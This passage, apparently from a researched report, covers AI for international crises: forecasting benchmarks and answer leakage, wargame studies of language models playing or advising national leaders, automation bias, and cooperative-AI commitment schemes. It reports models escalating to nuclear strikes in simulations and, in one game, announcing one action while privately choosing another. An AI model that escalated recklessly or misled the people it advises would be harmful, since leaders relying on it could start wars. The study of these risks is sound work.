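| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would score 68.9. Superforecasters and the best AI systems are therefore much better than guesswork but still very uncertain about the future.

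Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professionals and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of professionals with a team of leading bots. A negative score means the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
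| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison covered 99 questions, too few to rule out a modest lead for either side. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes it in more detail. Individual professionals still did well in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot. Combining more bots did not always help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best.

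Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which tend to be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for differences in difficulty between the old and new questions, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed to the large human lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared.

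Its objection that AI systems copy existing forecasts is harder to answer. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. The AI systems can see that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it added almost nothing of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 had done worse than the market price and that none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it.

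A leader in a crisis may have no prediction market forecast to copy, particularly if the question depends on secret information. The evidence that AI can forecast well is therefore strongest for short-term questions about public events, where the best systems now roughly equal very good human forecasters, and much weaker for new kinds of crisis.

### Forecasting a rival's progress

AI progress is one of the hardest subjects to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months, so that forecast's Brier score was (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90.

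This matters for the example of a developer that overestimates its rivals. A forecaster that underestimates AI progress would discourage panic, but it might also reassure a government whose rival really was ahead. A system that relies on public news also has little information about models that a rival has kept secret, and if nobody ever learns how good those models were, nobody can score the forecast. Intelligence gathering or inspections might do more to correct these false beliefs than a better forecasting system.

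### How answers leak into tests of past events

Testing an AI's forecasts on past events gives results immediately, but the test works only if the AI has no information about the outcomes. Its training data may include them. A search tool may also return an old article that someone updated after the event, or a page whose list of related stories reveals the outcome.

Even a small leak can matter. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.120, but it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores 0 on those. Its average becomes:

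(0.9 × 0.120) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.108

That apparent gain of 0.012 is almost as large as the real gain of 0.015 that language models made in a year on ForecastBench.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. It also reports that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. The share of questions affected could be higher, because the system reads many results for each question. The leaks may have made no difference, but even a small effect could account for a lead of 0.003.

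Live questions avoid the problem, but researchers have to wait for the answers. Researchers also can't use them to carry out one of the original proposals from 2021, which was to test forecasting systems on pivotal historical events. Almost any modern language model has been trained on text describing how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before October 1962, and there have been few comparable crises to test it on.

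### Rare events and false security

The most dangerous events are often rare, and the Brier score is a poor guide to forecasts of rare events. Suppose a certain kind of war has a 1% chance of starting in any given year. One forecaster always says 0% and another always gives the correct 1%. Their average scores are:

- **Always 0%:** (0.01 × 1²) + (0.99 × 0²) = 0.0100
- **Always 1%:** (0.01 × 0.99²) + (0.99 × 0.01²) = 0.0099

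The difference is only 0.0001, although the first forecaster has told leaders that the war is impossible. After 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the wars has started, in which case the first forecaster has the better score. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,600 questions.

Other scoring rules help a little. A logarithmic score strongly discourages forecasts of 0%, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens. But researchers would still need to see many rare events to tell whether 1% was a better estimate than 0.1%.

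The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb argues that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to extreme events. Zou and colleagues take this objection seriously and describe several ways that relying on forecasts could do harm. Leaders may treat a 3% risk as no risk at all, or postpone cheap precautions while they wait for a more reliable forecast. A yes-or-no question can also hide how bad an event might be. For example, the answer to "Will the war kill more than 1,000 people?" is yes whether the war kills 2,000 people or 20 million.

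Asking for a range of possible death tolls would deal with this last problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add such questions to its benchmark. Forecasters can also predict more frequent events that often come before a war, such as border clashes or the withdrawal of diplomats. Researchers could check those predictions much sooner, although a system that predicts border clashes well might still be wrong about which ones lead to war.

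Tetlock and two colleagues argue that forecasting and preparing for disasters are separate but complementary tasks. Governments often don't need a precise probability to prepare. For example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow was worth installing whether the chance of another crisis was 1% or 5% a year. On this view, Taleb's objection is a good reason not to rely on forecasts for extreme risks, but forecasts can still be useful for more common events.

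### Does better forecasting make AI more capable?

Forecasting research could have capability externalities, because a system that predicts events better may also make better plans, including harmful ones. Zou and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that very high IQ is a poor guide to forecasting skill in people, which suggests that forecasting is partly separate from general intelligence. To limit the risk, they suggest improving the software around existing models instead of the models themselves.

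Many developers have taken roughly this approach. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters. If that is right, most of the improvement has come from general models that companies were building anyway. Both the harmful side effects and the benefits of forecasting research may therefore be small. The benefits may be small because a government could wait six months and get similar forecasts from an ordinary chatbot.

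### Will leaders use the forecasts?

Governments have experimented with forecasting tournaments and prediction markets for more than two decades. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later ran a large tournament called ACE, which Tetlock's team won. It also ran a tournament that combined human and machine forecasts. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, and the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials, in 2020.

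These projects produced many forecasts, but examples of a forecast changing a decision are much harder to find. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* still describes wider use of crowd forecasting as "low-hanging fruit" for US intelligence. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting would help policymakers more if it fitted better with analysts' existing methods.

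Government use of AI forecasts is hard to trace, partly because intelligence agencies keep much of their work secret. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for a US government client. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, but nobody can judge the system without seeing its other forecasts. Even an accurate warning doesn't help much if the people who receive it don't believe it. American officials also warned their allies about the invasion months in advance, and several European governments doubted them.

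More recent reports are mostly about analysis. Pulse's *From Spies to Systems* reports that the CIA tested about 300 AI projects in 2025, including ones for finding patterns in large datasets and translating documents, and has produced its first intelligence report written autonomously by AI. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) proposed a set of models to warn of geopolitical events, but recommended that analysts treat their output as one kind of evidence, not as finished intelligence. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which examined how to present intelligence produced with AI to senior decision-makers.

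Leaders may have good reasons to ignore a forecast. De Neufville points out that a single probability is hard to act on, because a decision-maker also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. AI could help by answering hundreds of follow-up questions cheaply. For example, a leader might ask how likely an attack is if troops go to the border, and how likely it is if they stay at home.

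The answers could be badly misleading, even if they were perfectly calibrated. In this invented example, half of all periods are tense and half are calm:

| | Tense period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| How often the government sends troops | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of attack with troops | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of attack without troops | 30% | 2% |

Sending troops makes an attack less likely in both kinds of period. But the government mostly sends them when an attack is already likely, so across all periods, attacks follow 18% of decisions to send troops and only 5% of decisions not to. A leader who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that troops provoke attacks.

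A forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing cases where the level of tension is the same. Real crises differ in many more ways, and a system would have to account for all the important differences. According to Alexander, AI also had trouble with simpler "if" questions in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025. The institute is now studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which no government can do with a real crisis.

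## AI advice to leaders during a crisis

The other half of the 2021 proposal on decision-making was an advisory system to raise crucial considerations, since a good forecast is of little use to a leader who has asked the wrong question. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it could recall similar cases, propose options, supply base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and eventually note trade-offs. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that such a system might point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking.

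Language models are attractive as crisis advisers because they have learned from more history than any human adviser could remember and can search it in seconds. But Hendrycks and colleagues warned that leaders might rely on such tools too much, and that badly presented information could encourage them to take risks.

### An ambiguous radar warning

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states have been close to war for four days, since their warships collided. At 3:10 a.m., one state's coastal radar shows five fast objects heading for a naval base. They will arrive in 14 minutes, and getting the president on the phone takes three of those minutes.

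**Is the warning real?** Suppose the chance of an attack on any one day of the crisis is 1 in 1,000. The radar would show this pattern in 90% of attacks, but it also shows it by mistake on 1% of days without an attack. The chance that the warning is real is:

(0.001 × 0.9) / ((0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0.01)) = 0.083, or about 8%

Many people would guess something close to 90%, because they forget how rare attacks are. An AI adviser could correct that mistake at once. It could also work out how much a second sensor would help. Suppose a satellite misses only 5% of launches and wrongly reports one on 1% of quiet days. If it sees nothing, the chance of an attack falls sharply:

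| Assumed chance of attack that day | After the radar warning | After the satellite sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 8% |

The two rows use the same sensors and differ only in the first column, which is a judgement about the rival's intentions. If the system displayed "65%" without stating that assumption, leaders would not see the weakest part of the calculation. The figures in the last column also depend on the two sensors failing independently, which they would not if the same faulty software processed the data from both.

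**Has this happened before?** The system could bring up the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 to show leaders what to check. In 1979, for example, officers looked at the data coming directly from the sensors and found no missiles. The cases are less useful for judging whether a new warning is real. Every well-known warning of a nuclear attack has been false, so a system that relied on these cases would suggest a false alarm even during a real attack.

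**What are the options?** The president could wait for the satellite, telephone the rival, send ships out of the harbour, raise the alert level or retaliate with a nuclear strike. A tired president may never think of an option that the AI's list leaves out. Listing a nuclear strike beside a telephone call could also make the strike look like an ordinary choice.

An AI system could check whether a leader's orders fit together and flag any that a rival might misread. For example, a president who thinks the radar is probably faulty might still order bombers into the air as a precaution. The rival would see the bombers without knowing the reason. Pointing this out could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as long as the system didn't raise so many objections that people stopped reading them.

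If an AI system saves four minutes of staff work, the president could use that time to call the rival's leader, or could order a strike four minutes earlier.

### Language models in charge of countries

Most experiments on AI in crises have put language models in the leader's place. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The paper tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. It ran each combination ten times.

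Escalation scores for each action ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 simulated days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did much worse, with nuclear strikes making up about 7% of its actions.

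The average scores don't show how severe a model's worst actions were. From the neutral start, the ordinary GPT-4 took no violent action but still averaged 9.78, because repeated posturing raised its score. Llama 2 averaged only 4.44 but occasionally used nuclear weapons. A government choosing a model would probably care more about the nuclear strikes than about the average.

Rivera and colleagues gave some of the countries conflicting goals and tested only a limited range of instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) followed up by testing a model that was more likely to escalate. Small changes to its instructions, or to the setting that controls how random its answers are, strongly affected how far it escalated. This suggests that users can restrain a model fairly easily, but also that a staff officer could make one more aggressive with a few careless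 words in its instructions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a crisis game. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first round, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to recommend a response. The models played the same game separately from the experts, each simulating whole teams.

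GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. It became more likely to do so when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American service members, which may explain the result. Agreement with experts on most actions therefore does little to make a model's advice safe if the model differs on the few actions that could start a war.

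### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
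3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally turning into something more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

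GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its losses came mostly from showing restraint while its opponents escalated. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the deadline raised its median peak level from 175 to 900. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

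The models often recognised a danger without acting on it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, but GPT-5.2 launched an extreme attack. A human adviser can make the same mistake, but a leader who read Gemini's careful analysis might have trusted the prediction too much.

Payne's rules explain some of the violence. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that was losing near the deadline had little to gain from restraint, whereas a real leader might accept the loss of a province to avoid a nuclear war. The crises also varied with the deadlines, so other differences between them could have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. No people played the game, so it isn't clear whether they would have been calmer under the same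 rules.

### Asking a model what to do

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study, comes closer to testing advice because it asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about crises that might escalate. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences to the descriptions. They asked each model every question five times, with the possible answers in random order.

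In the escalation scenarios, the models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons: the rate was below 2% for every model. They recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. Identical questions also produced different advice:

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of questions | 13% |
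| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| Average of all eight models | 43% | 24% |

A leader who asked only once would not see this disagreement. Consistent advice also isn't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The advice also depended on the country. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear strategies. In the radar example, though, advisers trained on similar text might predict that one side will make threats that they would advise the other side not to make.

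Wording mattered less. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. But with a 2% chance on each turn, only about 28% of games of average length (roughly 16 turns) would include a nuclear strike. Most of the difference must therefore come from the rules, the deadlines or the way a long confrontation develops, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

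### From playing a leader to advising one

Simulations in which a model plays a leader show what could happen if a human leader accepted all of the model's advice. They are a useful warning because leaders in a hurry might accept most of it. Rivera and colleagues thought governments were more likely to use models as advisers than to let them act alone, but worried that people would come to follow the advice with so little thought that the model would in effect make the decisions.

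The simulations don't show how often a leader would reject bad advice, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that leaders acting alone do something reckless in 2% of crises, and that an AI adviser talks them out of half of these mistakes. The adviser also recommends something reckless in another 5% of crises. If leaders reject nine-tenths of those recommendations, the total is:

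(0.5 × 2%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.5%

The adviser has made the world slightly safer. But if leaders reject only half of the same AI model's reckless recommendations, the total is 3.5%, and they would have done better without the adviser.

Simulations also miss the harm an adviser can do without recommending anything aggressive, such as leaving the satellite's report out of a summary. Jensen and colleagues gave models a fixed list of answers, which excluded ordinary requests such as asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a military response held in reserve.

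### How people use a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a military scenario, then could change their answers after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

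In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closer to relying on it the right amount. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. Many political leaders probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group most likely to trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research in which time pressure, which is common in a crisis, made automation bias more likely.

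Military training might help people judge when to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

The study can't show that their training was the reason. The cadets took part in May 2025, about two years or more after the public, and many people had become familiar with chatbots by then. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The cadets were also identifying aircraft in an online survey, with no lives at stake.

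More accurate AI doesn't remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more of it when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have less reason to check a system that is almost always right, so they may be least prepared for its rare mistakes.

Distrust of computers can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling officers to be more sceptical of computers would have made that error more likely. Officers need to know when a particular system is reliable, which takes practice with cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong.

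### Designing a better adviser

People can judge a system more easily if it shows how uncertain it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a badly calibrated model to a chemical plant with faulty dials, which operators learn to ignore. They suggest that models give conditional probabilities. In the radar example, if the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, the system could report a 0.5% chance of attack if the satellite detects nothing and a much higher chance if it detects a launch. Another simple measure, suggested by the results of Jensen and colleagues, is to ask the system the same question several times and show the leader any disagreement among its answers.

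A system could also argue against whatever the leader seems to prefer. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen to challenge the other advisers' proposals. Language models may be poor substitutes for such advisers. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a discussion among experts, the simulated experts maintained a "farcical harmony", and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A president who asked one such model to play several advisers might get the same view from all of them. Using models from different developers might produce more real disagreement, since Jensen and colleagues found that nearly every pair of models differed significantly in the escalation scenarios.

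Payne's deadline results are a reason to slow decisions down where possible. Software could show how long the president can safely wait and which actions would be hard to reverse, but it can't lengthen a missile's flight time. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can risk waiting for the satellite, while a state that expects to lose all its missiles in the first strike may feel it has to fire. How much time a leader has depends more on weapons and military plans than on the design of the adviser.

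### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement was a political commitment that did not define human control or include a way to verify compliance. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still listed both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that have made some form of this commitment, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea were not on the list.

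The commitment rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it doesn't cover the advice given to the person who decides. In the radar example, a president with 11 minutes left and a single AI-written summary would still be in control under the Lima statement. A stricter rule could require officers to examine the original sensor data, or it could prohibit AI systems from recommending a nuclear strike. A rival would find it very hard to verify compliance with either rule.

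Other agreements deal with automation bias more directly. Under a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits.

### What recent wars suggest

Militaries have mostly used AI advice to choose targets, which is a different task from advising a president on whether to go to war. Kahn and colleagues write that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development, but armies have used several in combat. Ukraine's Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva combine battlefield data and make recommendations. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and US forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

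The clearest benefit so far is speed. Kahn and colleagues report that before that war, an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit also cut the time needed to identify a target accurately by a factor of 100.

Speed can increase the number of mistakes even if each decision is more likely to be right. Suppose officers approve 100 targets a day and get 2% of them wrong. If an AI system halves the error rate but lets them approve 1,000 a day, their mistakes rise from two a day to ten. If they had kept approving 100 and spent the extra time checking them, their mistakes would have fallen to one a day or fewer.

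People in the institution choose the standard of proof, and both accounts of how Israel used Lavender support this. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept.

The evidence that AI speeds up military decisions is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents escalation. AI systems have sped up targeting in real wars, while the hope that an AI adviser would calm a leader rests mainly on argument. Experiments with language models give reason to doubt their open-ended recommendations, which can change from one attempt to the next. The experiments provide less evidence about narrower tasks, such as calculating a base rate or finding the sensor that could settle a question. Officers can practise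 these tasks and check the results before a crisis, so starting with them is safer than asking a model what the president should do.

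## AI that helps rivals negotiate and keep promises

Even a leader with perfect advice needs the other side's agreement to settle a dispute. *Cooperative AI* is research on AI that helps people, states or other AI systems reach and keep mutually beneficial agreements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) set out the original programme, based on four things cooperation needs: understanding of other parties, communication with them, commitments, and institutions such as norms and courts.

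*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Aligning each AI with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users want different things.

### Why rational rivals fail to agree

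War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Dafoe and colleagues cite work by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who argue that rational rivals miss such settlements mainly because they lack information about each other, including each other's intentions, or because they cannot make binding promises.

An invented example shows how private information can cause a war. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The first state would expect to win 70 of the 100 if the second is weak, but only 40 if it is strong. A weak second state would therefore get 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting, and a strong one 60 − 10 = 50. The first state can demand 50, which either would accept, or 80, which only a weak state would accept. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is weak,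 its expected results are:

- **Demand 50:** 50
- **Demand 80:** (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 30) = 60

It demands 80 and accepts a 40% risk of war. A strong rival can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same to get 50 instead of 20. More intelligent negotiators would face the same problem. Hammond and colleagues warn that general progress in AI may not solve the problem, because the problem comes from the incentive to hide information rather than a lack of ability.

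Promises can fail even when both sides have all the relevant information. According to one hypothesis about the First World War, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not make a binding promise not to use that power later.

### Revealing one fact and searching for terms

In the example, the states can avoid war if a strong rival can prove its strength. The first state would demand 50 from a rival that offered proof. If the rival offered no proof, the first state would assume it was weak and demand 80. The rival would accept in either case.

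States often refuse to offer proof because it would reveal too much, such as where they keep their missiles. Cryptography can help. Dafoe and colleagues describe "structured transparency", in which the owner of some information lets others use it for one narrow purpose and keeps the rest private. For example, secure multi-party computation could let two governments run a calculation on their combined data without seeing each other's figures. An AI agent might also agree to reveal a fact only if guaranteed that doing so would not leave its side worse off. Because these methods don't verify that the underlying data is accurate, someone still has to check it, for example by confirming that the missiles exist.

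Other systems search for terms that both sides would accept. Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on AI training and a schedule of inspections. The first state values getting its way on the limit at 8 points and on inspections at 2, and the second has the opposite priorities. Each gets 5 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares about less. When a treaty has dozens of clauses, a computer can compare thousands of combinations of terms. Businesses already use automated negotiators. Walmart began using one in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers that its staff had no time to deal with individually.

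The search is only as good as the priorities each side enters, and both sides have reason to exaggerate theirs. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

### AI mediators

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, a language model system that looks for common ground in a group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants. People wrote their opinions on a social or political issue, the system drafted statements that the group might accept, and it revised them after participants criticised the drafts. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative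 and less biased. Many also moved towards a shared view.

This is good evidence that AI can draft a statement acceptable to people who disagree, but weaker evidence about diplomacy, because the participants were not bargaining over anything they could lose and so had little reason to hide their real positions. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. Diplomats who draft a text together may learn whom they can trust, and they could learn less about this if a machine did the drafting.

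Diplomats used a computer model to help them negotiate long before language models existed. At the United Nations conference on the law of the sea in the late 1970s, rich and poor countries disagreed about what mining companies should pay for minerals from the deep seabed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of a mine's costs and profits. Delegates used it to test each other's proposals, and it helped them agree on financial terms. The model helped with a disagreement about facts, but it could not bind a new government. In 1982, the Reagan administration refused to sign the finished treaty, largely because of its rules on seabed mining.

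### A promise that depends on the other side's promise

The promise problem is easiest to see in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states each choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to state A, and the second is the payoff to state B:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

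If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Talking doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

Now add a third option. A state can make a visible and binding commitment to hold back if the other state has made the same commitment, and to race otherwise. A's payoffs become:

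| | B restrains without a commitment | B races | B makes the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains without a commitment** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A races** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **A makes the commitment** | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A does at least as well by making the commitment as by racing, and does better if B has made it too. Once both have committed, neither has a reason to switch to racing, which would cut its payoff from 3 to 2. A state also risks nothing by committing first, because if its rival refuses, both race and get 2, as before.

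All of this assumes that each state can see whether the other's commitment is real. Suppose that a state can fake the commitment and race in secret, and that the fake passes inspection with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is:

(q × 4) + ((1 − q) × 2) = 2 + 2q

Faking beats the honest payoff of 3 only if *q* is above 50%, so even a mediocre inspection would deter it. But if racing against a restrained rival had a payoff of 10 instead of 4, faking would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above 12.5%. A technology that is expected to give a decisive advantage therefore needs much better inspection. Going first would also become risky, because a state that trusted a fake would get 1 instead of 2.

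### Agents that read each other's code

Software could make such commitments more easily than governments can, because one program can read another's code before it chooses. If each state hands its decision to a program, the simplest solution is for both to use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This solution is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

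*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem doomed to wait for each other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of the circle:

1. Let X be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If X had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true.
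3. The formal system in which the programs search for proofs is strong enough to prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.
5. X therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true claims about the programs. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have checked this kind of cooperation by computer. The original FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real machine can do, but later work covers programs with limited resources.

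These proofs are still far from supporting a treaty. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) apply the same mathematics to institutions, assuming that each can see the other's true operating procedures. Even then, some designs that look hostile turn out to cooperate, and some that look cooperative do not. In practice, a government can publish one set of rules and follow another. An AI agent's published code might also differ from the code that is running, and checking this is partly a matter of inspecting chips and data centres. Moreover, a modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

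The model can get around this last difficulty by writing a short program that acts on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked each model whether each of 239 human-written strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with almost every name in the code scrambled. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

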